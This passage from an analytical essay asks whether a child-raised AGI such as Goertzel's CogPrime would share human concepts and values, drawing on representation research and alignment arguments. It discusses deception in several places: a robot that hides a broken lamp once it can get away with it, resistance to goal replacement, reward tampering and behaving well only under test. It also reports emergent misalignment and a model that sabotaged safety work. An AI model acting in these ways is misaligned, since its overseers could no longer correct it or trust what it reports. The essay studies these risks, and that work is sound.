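Learning from the same world may reduce these differences more than the example suggests. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks with different designs and training data are coming to represent the world in the same way. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences likewise show only part of the world, and a good enough learner should work out the world that produced them.

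Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different networks to come to represent things in similar ways. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent things than a network that does one. Large networks are more likely than small ones to be able to reach the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency gets stronger as networks grow.

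To test the idea, they had to compare networks that share no units. A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, its representation, and gives similar lists to things it treats as similar. Two networks' lists may differ in length and meaning, so the researchers compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten pictures that a vision model placed closest to it. They then found the ten captions that a language model placed closest to that picture's caption, and counted how many of the ten matched. The score is

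m = (1/n) · Σ |A_i ∩ B_i| / k

where n is the number of pairs, k is the number of neighbours (here ten), and A_i and B_i are the two sets of neighbours for pair i. Identical arrangements score 1.

The highest score was about 0.16, which means the two models shared an average of 1.6 of every ten neighbours. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 of every ten. The effect is therefore real but small, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

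Language models that were better at predicting text were also closer to the vision models, and this trend impressed people more than the score did. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Language models had also learned from text alone to arrange colours roughly as people perceive them.

Huh and colleagues list several limits to the convergence they describe. Models that learn only from text or only from images lack some of the information in the other, because a sentence cannot fully convey a solar eclipse and a picture can hardly convey a belief in free speech. Researchers also often try to make AI human-like, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Huh and colleagues had not yet seen the same convergence in robotics, the field closest to Goertzel's plan.

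### How the evidence has held up

Some of the similarity came from the method of measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several common measures rise with a network's size even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two networks with 30 layers each have 900 chances of a lucky match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that each picture had the wrong caption, and measured how much similarity remained. After this correction, the trend towards agreement on the overall arrangement largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were close neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

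Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement about neighbours was coarse. Among 1,024 captioned pictures, there may be few cars, so a vision model and a language model pick the same ones as neighbours for a photo of a car. Among millions, the vision model picks a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. With 15 million picture-caption pairs, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In similar tests, scores between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so a larger collection doesn't destroy agreement in general.

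The study also tested whether stronger language models had continued to become more similar to vision models. The trend partly continued when strength was measured by tests of everyday language, but levelled off when it was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Longer captions increased the similarity only up to about 100 to 250 words. The study concludes that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

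Other researchers dispute what the models share. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all the items in each model into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. More capable models were more alike in which items they placed together, both across the whole tree and among close neighbours. The similarity was weaker when the distances also had to match. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), which compares language models with one another, reports strong similarity in the overall arrangement and weaker similarity among neighbours. This is nearly the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found between vision and language, so a result for one set of models and measures may not hold for another.

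For a machine like CogPrime, the source of the similarity matters more. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models before and after training. On a scale from 0 to 1, untrained models with random weights had a similarity of 0.864, while trained models had only 0.612. The untrained models had learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their shared design or from the measure itself, which Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated. A system built from logic, evolved programs and an internal economy would not share that design.

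Better evidence suggests that the world partly shapes how a system represents it. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared vision networks with different designs, tasks and training images. The networks shared a small set of dimensions, meaning directions along which their representations vary, and these shared dimensions best matched scans of human brains. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of them hardly changed its resemblance to the brain.

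There is good evidence that different vision systems find some of the same broad structure, but much weaker evidence that they converge on the same detailed concepts. Even the broad structure may come partly from people, who chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. A network can therefore pick up human categories from its data without discovering them in the world.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot settle what a representation is about. If a unit responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, it might stand for "horse" and sometimes make mistakes, or it might stand for "horse or cow in the dark" and never make one. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Two networks could both have such a unit and get a high similarity score, but the score would not show which description was right. The paper suggests that a stronger version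 of the hypothesis would take into account how a system uses its representations in a task.

### The case for divergence

For several years, better vision networks were also better models of the brain. In the early 2010s, neuroscientists found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much like neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, which primates use for the same task. Many expected the match to improve as the networks did.

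In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) compared 135 networks with recordings of neurons in two monkeys. For each network, they found the combination of units that best predicted the neurons' responses to some pictures, then tested the prediction on pictures they had left out. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things associated with faces, whereas a highly accurate network responded strongly to backgrounds.

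*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), a later review, reports that on a public benchmark, networks matched monkey neurons more closely as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%. At that point they explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses, but the match declined as accuracy rose further. In a second comparison, a 2023 network that beat people on ImageNet matched the cortex only about as well as a 2019 network. The review also describes a game in which people marked the parts of a picture that helped to identify the object. The most accurate networks relied on different parts, including background textures and printed labels.

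This supports the claim that equal ability doesn't require equal methods. It gives less support to the case for copying the brain's wiring. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to rely on the same parts of pictures as people do. The networks then predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better, although their design was no more brain-like than before. The researchers concluded that training was a much bigger cause of the mismatch than architecture.

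Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for differences that ordinary pictures would never reveal. Metamers are things that differ physically but look or sound the same to an observer. For example, a screen can mix red and green light to make a yellow that looks the same to us as pure yellow light. The researchers made metamers for neural networks in four steps:

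1. They gave a network a natural picture and recorded the activity at one of its stages.
2. They started a new picture as random noise.
3. They adjusted the noise until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. Every later stage then matched too, so the network gave both pictures the same label.
4. They asked people to sort the new picture into one of 16 categories.

People could usually recognise metamers made from a network's early stages. They did little better than guessing with metamers from the late stages, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks, two networks that recognised spoken words, and networks that had learned without labels. Changes to training or design made some metamers easier to recognise, but late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural pictures in every network the researchers tested.

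Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers as people, so each network had learned to ignore its own set of differences between pictures. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of convergence. Like the two learners in the red circle example, the networks and the people agreed on ordinary photographs but disagreed on pictures neither had seen before.

These experiments used networks that are now old, and later tests have had mixed results. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that networks with various designs, sizes and training can match human behaviour well, though the layer that matches best varies a great deal. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that handles text and images, still judged similarity differently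 from people. Neither test used metamers or recordings from the cortex, so they don't show whether newer models still have those differences.

### Training on human judgements

In a *Nature* paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried to remove the difference. They started with a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. If most people pick a fish over two dogs, they evidently consider the dogs more alike. Vision networks often did well with close relatives, such as breeds of dog, but were worse at broad relationships. One network placed lizards near plants and fruit because the pictures had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

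People can't judge enough pictures to train a large network, so Muttenthaler and colleagues built a teacher model to imitate them. They adjusted an existing vision model's representations to fit people's choices and how uncertain those choices were. The teacher matched 61.7% of human choices in new cases. Because people disagree with one another, the best possible score was about 67%, while guessing would give 33%. The teacher then judged a very large number of ImageNet triplets, and the researchers used its judgements to retrain other networks, with a penalty for changing their weights too much.

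To check the result, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people. On broad comparisons, the original networks matched the majority's choice 36 to 57% of the time. After retraining, they matched it 66 to 69% of the time, more often than an individual person did (62%). Retraining also moved the networks' representations of lizards closer to those of other animals.

The retrained networks also generalised better. When they learned new categories from one labelled example each, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one network became 2.7 times as accurate at identifying pet breeds. On a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool networks, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

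This is compatible with the finding that more accurate networks became less like us, because the two results concern different kinds of success. The background of a photograph can be a useful clue when the test photographs resemble the training ones, but it becomes misleading when they don't. Human categories seem to help most when data is scarce or conditions are unfamiliar. A machine that has to manage in many environments may therefore be more likely to develop human-like concepts than one that only labels photographs.

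But the improvement came from human judgements rather than human-like experience. In the same study, networks trained on Ecoset, a collection of images meant to reflect what matters in people's natural surroundings, had severe difficulty matching human judgements, so better images alone were not enough. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that similarity depends on context and may vary between people and cultures, and that engineers may not want to copy the flaws in human judgement.

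### A test with bodies

Nearly all of these systems learned from stored pictures, recordings or text and had no body. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) states that convergence is largely unexplored among networks that predict the results of actions. A body might make a machine's concepts more human. For example, a robot that walks around a lizard sees the background change while the lizard stays the same, so it may be less likely to confuse the lizard with its background.

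A body could also increase the differences, because a learner that acts chooses part of its own experience. If one robot has an innate drive to seek new things and another to watch faces, they will see different things in the same nursery.

Researchers could test this by training several designs of learner in the same simulated nursery, with the same virtual body. They would need at least two copies of each design, with different random starting weights, to measure how much disagreement arises by chance. They would keep certain combinations, such as red circles, out of the nursery, then test every machine on those combinations and on picking the odd one out among new objects. They would also check whether each machine could recognise metamers made for the others. If experience mostly determines how the machines think, different designs should agree with one another almost as well as copies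 of the same design do. Each design should agree mainly with its own copies if inductive bias matters more.

Another group of machines should receive recordings of what the first group sensed but not control a body. Richard Held and Alan Hein did something similar with kittens in 1963. One kitten walked around in a harness linked to a basket, which carried another kitten through the same movements, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal visual control of its movements. By comparing the two groups of machines, researchers could separate the effect of acting from the effect of seeing.

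Fellous and colleagues recommend building realistic simulated bodies and worlds, which would supply much of the equipment needed to compare machines with one another. Comparing the machines with people would still be harder, because no child can grow up in the simulation.

### When a difference matters

Many differences in thinking are harmless. The blind people who worked out what animals look like reached much the same answers as people who had seen them. Koepke and colleagues cite research in which networks behave alike although their internal representations don't match. Conversely, *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that language models with similar representations can reason differently. A machine's representations therefore don't reliably predict whether it will behave as people expect.

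Even a difference in behaviour may cause little trouble if people know about it. A colour-blind electrician's colleagues, for example, know which wires to label. Metamers that look like noise are unlikely to turn up in a nursery by accident, although someone who wanted to fool the robot could make them.

The harder cases are those in which the upbringing hides a difference in how the machine thinks. Suppose a robot is taught that it may throw soft toys but not hard ones, and all the soft toys in its nursery are red and all the hard ones are blue. Its teacher thinks it has learned to go by softness, but it has learned to go by colour. The difference doesn't affect its behaviour until somebody brings in a red wooden block, which the robot treats as safe to throw.

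Ordinary testing might not catch this. If one toy in a thousand breaks the pattern, the robot will be right about 99.9% of the time, and a test with 1,000 randomly chosen toys has a 37% chance of including no exceptions (0.999^1000). Testers can do better by deliberately including toys that break such patterns, but they have to think of the patterns first. People who think in terms of softness may not suspect that a robot is using colour.

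It would help if the robot were unsure when people are, because it could then stop and ask. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured something similar by comparing a network's uncertainty with how long people took to answer. On broad comparisons, the correlation was at most 0.18 for the original networks and about 0.5 after retraining.

CogPrime might have another advantage, because it would store some of its knowledge as explicit links. An engineer could in principle find the link between red toys and throwing, and correct it. But much of what the robot had learned would be in its weak links and perception network, which would be far harder to read. Correcting the concept would also not be enough if the robot knew which toys were hard and didn't mind hitting someone with one.

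## Would a machine raised like a child come to share human values?

Most children who know that being hit by a hard toy hurts are reluctant to throw one at somebody, at least some of the time, and their parents tend to think their teaching is part of the reason. Goertzel hopes good teachers could have a similar effect on CogPrime.

### Ethical goals and a good school

Goertzel claims that an AGI such as CogPrime, with common-sense ethical goals and rigorous methods for reasoning about uncertain facts, should reliably behave much better than any human. This is somewhat plausible. People often fail to do what they know they should because they are tired, angry or greedy, or because they have talked themselves into an excuse. A machine with none of these weaknesses might keep every promise it made.

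However, the claim assumes a system that already has ethical goals, and getting them into the system is most of the problem. Goertzel also doesn't mention upbringing in this claim, but he and Pitt add it to the plan in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They doubt that anyone can guarantee an advanced AGI will treat people well, so they look for ways to improve the odds.

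Goertzel and Pitt want the system to use all six of CogPrime's kinds of memory when it makes ethical decisions, because they think a mature mind needs them all working together. For example, a child tempted by a friend's biscuit may remember what happened the last time she took one, wince at the thought of the friend's face, recall a rule about sharing, or leave the biscuit alone out of habit. She also has to notice that there is an ethical question and weigh the biscuit against other things she wants.

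Their advice on teaching will be familiar to parents. The AGI should learn to share with its playmates before anyone lectures it on the nature of justice. Teachers should follow their own rules where it can see them, put it in situations where it has to make a real choice, and explain the reasons for their praise and blame. At first, its goals would favour winning the teacher's approval. Many people might also teach it at once through online games. Goertzel and Pitt suggest giving more weight to feedback from people whom other players accept, though they admit that acceptance is hard to measure. (By that rule, a popular bully would count for more than an unpopular saint.)

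But they deliberately avoid modeling the AGI's motives on human ones. They trace human empathy partly to touch between infants and parents, and to people's ability to breathe in time with one another, neither of which a plastic robot or a game character would have. They also point out that people are often unethical, especially when they have a lot of power and no oversight. So they would give the AGI a few explicit top-level goals and let it work out subgoals. They warn that other processes in the system might still make it act against its stated goals. The game characters they were building at the time had goals such as keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, which the team had not chosen with friendliness in mind.

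Goertzel and Pitt would use the usual methods of moral education on a machine that lacks many of the human motives those methods rely on.

### The lever and the machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of AGI, had already criticised plans of this kind. In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a scene from an old television series that someone had told him about. The heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialise and fly through asteroids. They prise the lever that controls this power off the alien bridge and carry it to their own ship, which can then dematerialise too.

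Yudkowsky thinks that people who hope to raise a kind AI overlook what upbringing depends on. Loving parents help to make a child kind because evolution has given the child's brain machinery that responds to love in this way. People notice the parents, who differ from one family to the next, but don't think to mention the machinery, because it is hidden and nearly everyone has it. If every child in a town had identical machinery, upbringing might account for all the differences in kindness between them, but that wouldn't show that upbringing alone was enough to make them kind.

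He also argues from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold and connect that sense to its fur. Someone who saw the coat appear each winter might think the cold alone produced it. Similarly, a mind that becomes kind if its parents are kind needs more machinery than one that is kind regardless, so a programmer who can't write the simpler mind can't write the more complicated one either. And a machine that only maximises the number of paperclips would still do so after a loving childhood.

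Gua the chimpanzee, who shared a home with Donald Kellogg and never learned to speak, shows how much the effect of an upbringing depends on the learner. Yudkowsky's historical example, the Soviet Union's failure to raise selfless workers, is weaker. Soviet children also grew up with shortages, fear and official lies, so it was not a clean test of upbringing. An AI might also be more malleable than a person, since its developers can directly adjust its rewards and even its memories.

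In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for sulking at users and threatening some of them, though nobody had written code for either behaviour. It had presumably picked them up from human writing. This counts against another claim in Yudkowsky's essay, that an AI would resent its low status, like a sullen teenager, only if programmers explicitly wrote that reaction into it.

In *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares no longer base the case on what programmers would have to write, because nobody writes a modern AI's behaviour by hand. They argue instead that training produces a system so unlike a child that it will end up with different values and react differently to the same kindergarten. They add that an AI can imitate human traits without having them, just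 as an AI that imitates a drunk doesn't get drunk.

The comparison with a drunk doesn't fully support the argument, because drunkenness is a state of the body, whereas people mostly want good conduct from a kind machine. If the machine kept acting kindly in unfamiliar situations, with great power and nobody watching, few people would care whether its kindness was an imitation. The worry is still serious, because nobody knows whether an imitation would continue under those conditions.

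### What Byrnes thinks the machinery is

Byrnes shares this pessimism, but he tries to identify the brain mechanisms involved. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) he traces compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness to some of the inborn drives in the brain's steering system. In *Social drives 1* (2025) he divides the circuit he considers most important into four sources of reward, which he calls sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation. Sympathy and approval mainly affect how people treat their friends, while schadenfreude and provocation affect how they treat their enemies.

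Approval matters most for a machine raised like a child. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, explains it with an imaginary acquaintance called Zoe. When he and Zoe are paying attention to each other and she seems to feel good, his brain rewards him, and when she seems to feel bad, he feels bad too. The effect spreads to times when Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think. He suspects this happens thousands of times a day, and that it explains why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

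A programmer might try to copy this with a button that the teacher secretly presses to reward the robot whenever she notices it following a rule. Byrnes thinks the robot would then aim to be noticed following rules, and would deceive people when that worked better. The button depends on what the teacher sees, but human approval reward, in his account, also responds to a person's own thoughts. A girl alone in a kitchen who thinks of stealing a biscuit may picture her grandmother's face and feel bad before she has done anything.

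According to Byrnes, almost all the reward systems AI researchers have described work like the button, and nobody yet knows how to program the human kind. An AI that learns mainly from rewards will therefore lack approval reward unless someone finds out how to build it and chooses to.

Byrnes's account is still largely a hypothesis. It proposes one group of neurons for treating a person as a friend and another for treating a person as an enemy, but in the discussion under *Social drives 2* he says that, as far as he knows, these groups are "not yet known to science". In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* he recommends that researchers reverse-engineer the real circuits. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* supports this general direction, describing the signals that drive learning as "deeply underexplored" in AI. Byrnes doesn't promise that success would make AGI safe. Replying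 to a reader of *6 reasons*, he said he had strong concerns that approval reward wouldn't work in an AGI, though he had no proof that it couldn't.

Research on children supports his general claim better than it supports his particular circuit. In a 2016 study of 561 families with adopted toddlers, Luke Hyde and colleagues found that toddlers whose birth mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous, showing less guilt and concern for others. This was true although the toddlers had little or no contact with those mothers. The link was weaker when the adoptive mother gave plenty of praise and encouragement. Inheritance and kind parenting both mattered among children who all had human brains, and CogPrime would differ from any of these toddlers far more than they differed from one another.

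### A robot that aims to please

CogPrime has its own version of the teacher's button, because pleasing the teacher is one of its top-level goals. Suppose a young CogPrime breaks a lamp while the teacher is out of the room. It estimates that if it owns up, there is a 60% chance that she will be pleased with it at the end of the day. If it hides the pieces and she never finds them, the chance is 90%. If she does find them, it is only 10%. With q as the chance that she finds them, hiding the pieces gives

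0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.9 − 0.8q

Hiding is better than owning up whenever this exceeds 0.6, which happens when q is below 0.375. A child-level robot that is bad at hiding things might put q at 0.7. Hiding would then give it only a 34% chance of a pleased teacher, so it owns up. A far more capable robot might put q at 0.02, which raises that chance to 88%, so it hides the pieces. Both robots have the same goal and schooling, but the more capable one is dishonest because it is better at hiding things.

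Kinder teaching helps only up to a point. If the teacher responds so warmly to confessions that owning up gives an 85% chance, a robot hides the pieces only when q is below about 0.06, but the capable robot still hides them. To remove the temptation altogether, the teacher would have to be as pleased with a confession as with an unbroken lamp, and then the robot would have no reason to be careful with lamps.

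An artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have many more options. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes considers algorithms that search for whatever actions best achieve an objective. He argues that if such an algorithm has the innocent objective of making a human happy, its best plan may be to drug the human by force. Similarly, he argues, an objective of not lying tends to become an objective of not getting caught lying.

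The rigorous reasoning that is supposed to make CogPrime more ethical than people could therefore make it worse. If its goal is slightly wrong, a rigorous reasoner is more likely to find the cases where achieving that goal no longer does what its designers wanted than a careless one, which will mostly do ordinary things.

A system this intelligent would probably realise that the teacher didn't want to be drugged. But it would act on that knowledge only if one of its goals was to respect her wishes, which is different from pleasing her.

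Goertzel could reply that pleasing the teacher is only one goal, suitable for a beginner. His team could make honesty a goal in its own right, and if that goal had enough weight, the robot would admit what it had done, no matter how good it was at hiding things. This is an advantage of explicit goals, but it works only if the robot has the same concept of honesty as people do. A learner can easily pick up a different concept that fits every example in the nursery.

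### When the robot can rewrite itself

Goertzel expects a sufficiently advanced system of this kind to improve itself radically by rewriting its own programs, using methods such as automated theorem proving. Suppose that before then, the engineers decide that pleasing the teacher was a poor goal and want to replace it. The robot will probably cooperate if it cares only about whether she is pleased today. But if it is trying to please her as often as possible over the next ten years, it has a reason to resist, because it would put less effort into pleasing her once it had a different goal.

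Byrnes regards this resistance as normal for an AI that plans ahead. An AI with the goal of curing cancer has a reason to keep that goal until it finds a cure, because it is less likely to find one if its goal changes. People are often happy for their values to change over the years. Byrnes attributes this to approval reward too, since our friends may admire us for changing.

A system that can edit itself could also cheat. CogPrime would judge whether the teacher is pleased from what it sees and hears, and altering the program that reads her face might be easier than pleasing her. Goertzel and Pitt mention the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems will tend to avoid this kind of cheating and protect their real goals. If he is right, the engineers can worry less about the system altering its face-reading program, but they will have more trouble replacing its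 goal.

Goertzel and Pitt suggest tying each top-level goal to a network of related concepts, so that it would be hard to remove. One of these goals would be to understand the others better. They also want the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with a built-in motive for the system to consult people about changes. These precautions are sensible, but the motive to consult people would also have to survive self-improvement, and a goal designed to be hard to remove would be hard to correct if it turned out to be wrong.

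They also propose a community of AGIs with similar ethics, which could correct any member that started to behave badly. They admit the others would be helpless if that member suddenly became much more intelligent than them.

### Goertzel's replies

Goertzel knew these worries well. The Singularity Institute had helped to fund OpenCog in 2008, and he held the title of Director of Research there, although OpenCog was the only research he directed. Two years later, people influenced by the institute were filling the comments on his blog with hopes that his project would fail, so that it wouldn't kill everyone. He responded with *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010). He couldn't find a clear statement of the argument that AGI would probably destroy humanity, so he constructed one himself from four premises:

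| Premise | Goertzel's response |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random would probably not be friendly to people | Reasonably plausible, but he isn't convinced |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them | Doubtful, because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms |
| Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself extremely fast | Possible, but very unlikely until an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human |
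| Such rapid improvement will probably end in disaster unless someone has proved the AGI safe in advance | Nobody can estimate this yet, and a proof is probably infeasible |

Goertzel accepts that the argument makes sense if all four premises are true. His reply about fragility is his weakest. Human values have varied a great deal through history, but the people who held them had much the same inborn drives, which CogPrime wouldn't have.

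He has a better case against the premise about random minds, since nobody builds an AGI by choosing a mind at random. But Byrnes's argument rests on how a capable AI finds its actions, not on that premise, and he agrees that ruthlessness would be a very strange thing to expect of a random mind. Yudkowsky's argument about the lever would apply even to a single robot that never got any smarter, so it doesn't depend on random minds or rapid self-improvement either.

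Goertzel proposes building early systems such as "artificial toddlers", studying their ethics as well as their intelligence, and using the results to decide what to do next. He thinks an AGI would learn human values best by interacting with people, because people grasp their values mostly through habit, empathy and remembered events, and could hardly write them down. He may well be right that this is the best way to teach a machine what people value.

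Raising a machine like a child is not a fully reliable way to find out whether it shares human values. A robot toddler that always owns up may do so only because it is bad at hiding things. Researchers could partly solve this by making hiding easy, for example by leaving the robot alone with a lamp it has broken and an open rubbish chute, and watching through a camera it doesn't know about. But this test will become less informative as the robot gets better at recognising tests.

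In an online exchange with critics of the nursery plan, Goertzel asked which properties a mind needs for a kind upbringing to work, and how the critics knew that so few minds have them. One critic answered that sociopaths have nearly the same brains as everyone else, yet nobody can reliably teach them to share our values. This is a good reason to think that small differences between brains can matter a lot, but an engineer might still be able to build in whatever sociopaths lack. The critics had no list of the necessary properties. Byrnes is trying to produce one in his work on social drives.

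### Values learned in a lifetime

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope deny that evolution built detailed machinery for human values into the brain, a claim that Yudkowsky relies on and Goertzel's essay hardly discusses. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), they argue that genes supply a largely unorganised cortex, powerful ways of learning, and some fairly simple rewards. Genes would have great difficulty specifying a reward for a friend's happiness, because the brain has no concept of a friend until the child has learned one.

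Their main example is a baby drinking juice. The taste of sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to it, such as reaching for a pouch of juice in plain sight. Later the child learns to look for juice in the next room, and eventually to plan how to get it. These habits and plans form what Turner and Pope call a shard, a part of the mind that steers the child towards juice in situations like the ones that led to reward before. Other rewards produce shards concerned with other things, including people. An adult's values result from many shards competing and bargaining over what to do.

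On this theory, a learner comes to value the things that led to its rewards, and needn't care about the reward itself. The lamp story could therefore end differently. A robot that has admitted to a hundred accidents, and been praised each time, may come to value admitting them. When it later becomes good at hiding things, it will judge the plan to hide the pieces by the values it already has, and may reject it.

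This is the best argument for giving a machine a childhood, because it gives teachers a reason to start while the machine is still too weak to deceive them. It applies less well to CogPrime than to a simpler learner, because when CogPrime pursues its explicit goals, it picks whichever procedure it predicts will achieve them, as in the calculation about the lamp. Habits would still have some influence. Goertzel and Pitt intend part of the system's activity to be spontaneous, and they expect its early patterns of attention to fade slowly and perhaps to protect what it first learned about ethics. But they want explicit goals to play a central role.

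Under shard theory, engineers must also choose the rewards. If values grow out of rewards, a robot rewarded for a full battery and new information will come to value things connected with those, however kind its teachers are. Turner and Pope think fairly simple rewards were enough to produce human values. Byrnes agrees with them that the cortex learns nearly everything it knows, but he finds their theory an unsatisfying explanation of why people aren't ruthless, and thinks people need a special social reward.

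An experiment could help decide between them. Researchers could raise two groups of simple robots in the same nursery, with the same teachers. One group would have only basic rewards, and the other would also have the best imitation of approval reward they could program. They would then leave each robot alone with a broken lamp. If the robots with basic rewards owned up as often as the others, even after being made much better at hiding things, that would be good evidence for Turner and Pope. If they didn't, the result would favour Byrnes, though a defender of shard theory could say the researchers had chosen the wrong basic rewards.

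### What language models add

Language models learn from records of human lives without living one. They usually behave considerately, although they have no hypothalamus. This counts against the strongest version of the lever argument, because a machine can evidently acquire a good deal of human moral behaviour without human biology.

Byrnes attributes the good behaviour of today's models to imitation, since they learn to predict what people would write and most people aren't ruthless. He thinks these models get nearly all their abilities this way. He expects this protection to disappear once AI systems get most of their ability from searching for actions that bring results, which he considers the only route to superintelligence. One reader objected that developers already train language models increasingly by reward, and that such models might keep the human-like goals they started with.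 In the same discussion, Byrnes imagined sealing millions of models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He argues that to make scientific progress there, they would have to choose which new ideas to keep by judging their results, and that over the centuries the influence of the human writing they started with would fade. If he is right, the good behaviour of today's models doesn't show how a system that relies mainly on searching for actions that bring results would behave.

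Some experiments have tested how stable the good behaviour is. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that has a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model then began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

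In a control experiment, the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the same flawed code didn't have this effect. So the model evidently learned more than how to write bad code. It seems to have learned what sort of assistant would put a flaw in someone's program without telling them.

Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found patterns of activity inside such models that were also strong when the models read text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening one of these patterns made the models behave badly more often, and weakening it had the opposite effect. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers found a similar effect in a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks while being trained by reward, and then went on to sabotage AI safety work.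 When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

These experiments offer some support to both sides. A small bad lesson spread widely, and a good one might spread as widely, which is encouraging for teachers. But the lesson's effect depended on what the model had already learned from human writing, which is full of villains and decent people. A CogPrime that had learned only from blocks, balls and a teacher would not have read about such characters, so it couldn't take on the role of either.

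None of the models in these experiments had a body, a childhood or an explicit list of goals that an engineer could read. We can therefore learn little from the results about whether CogPrime's goals would stay stable, or whether a childhood would help.

The evidence from language models applies more directly to the systems Goertzel is building now. OmegaClaw uses ordinary language models for its conversations, so an OmegaClaw robot would start nursery with manners already learned from human writing. If it admitted breaking the lamp on its first day, its honesty would have little to do with its teachers.
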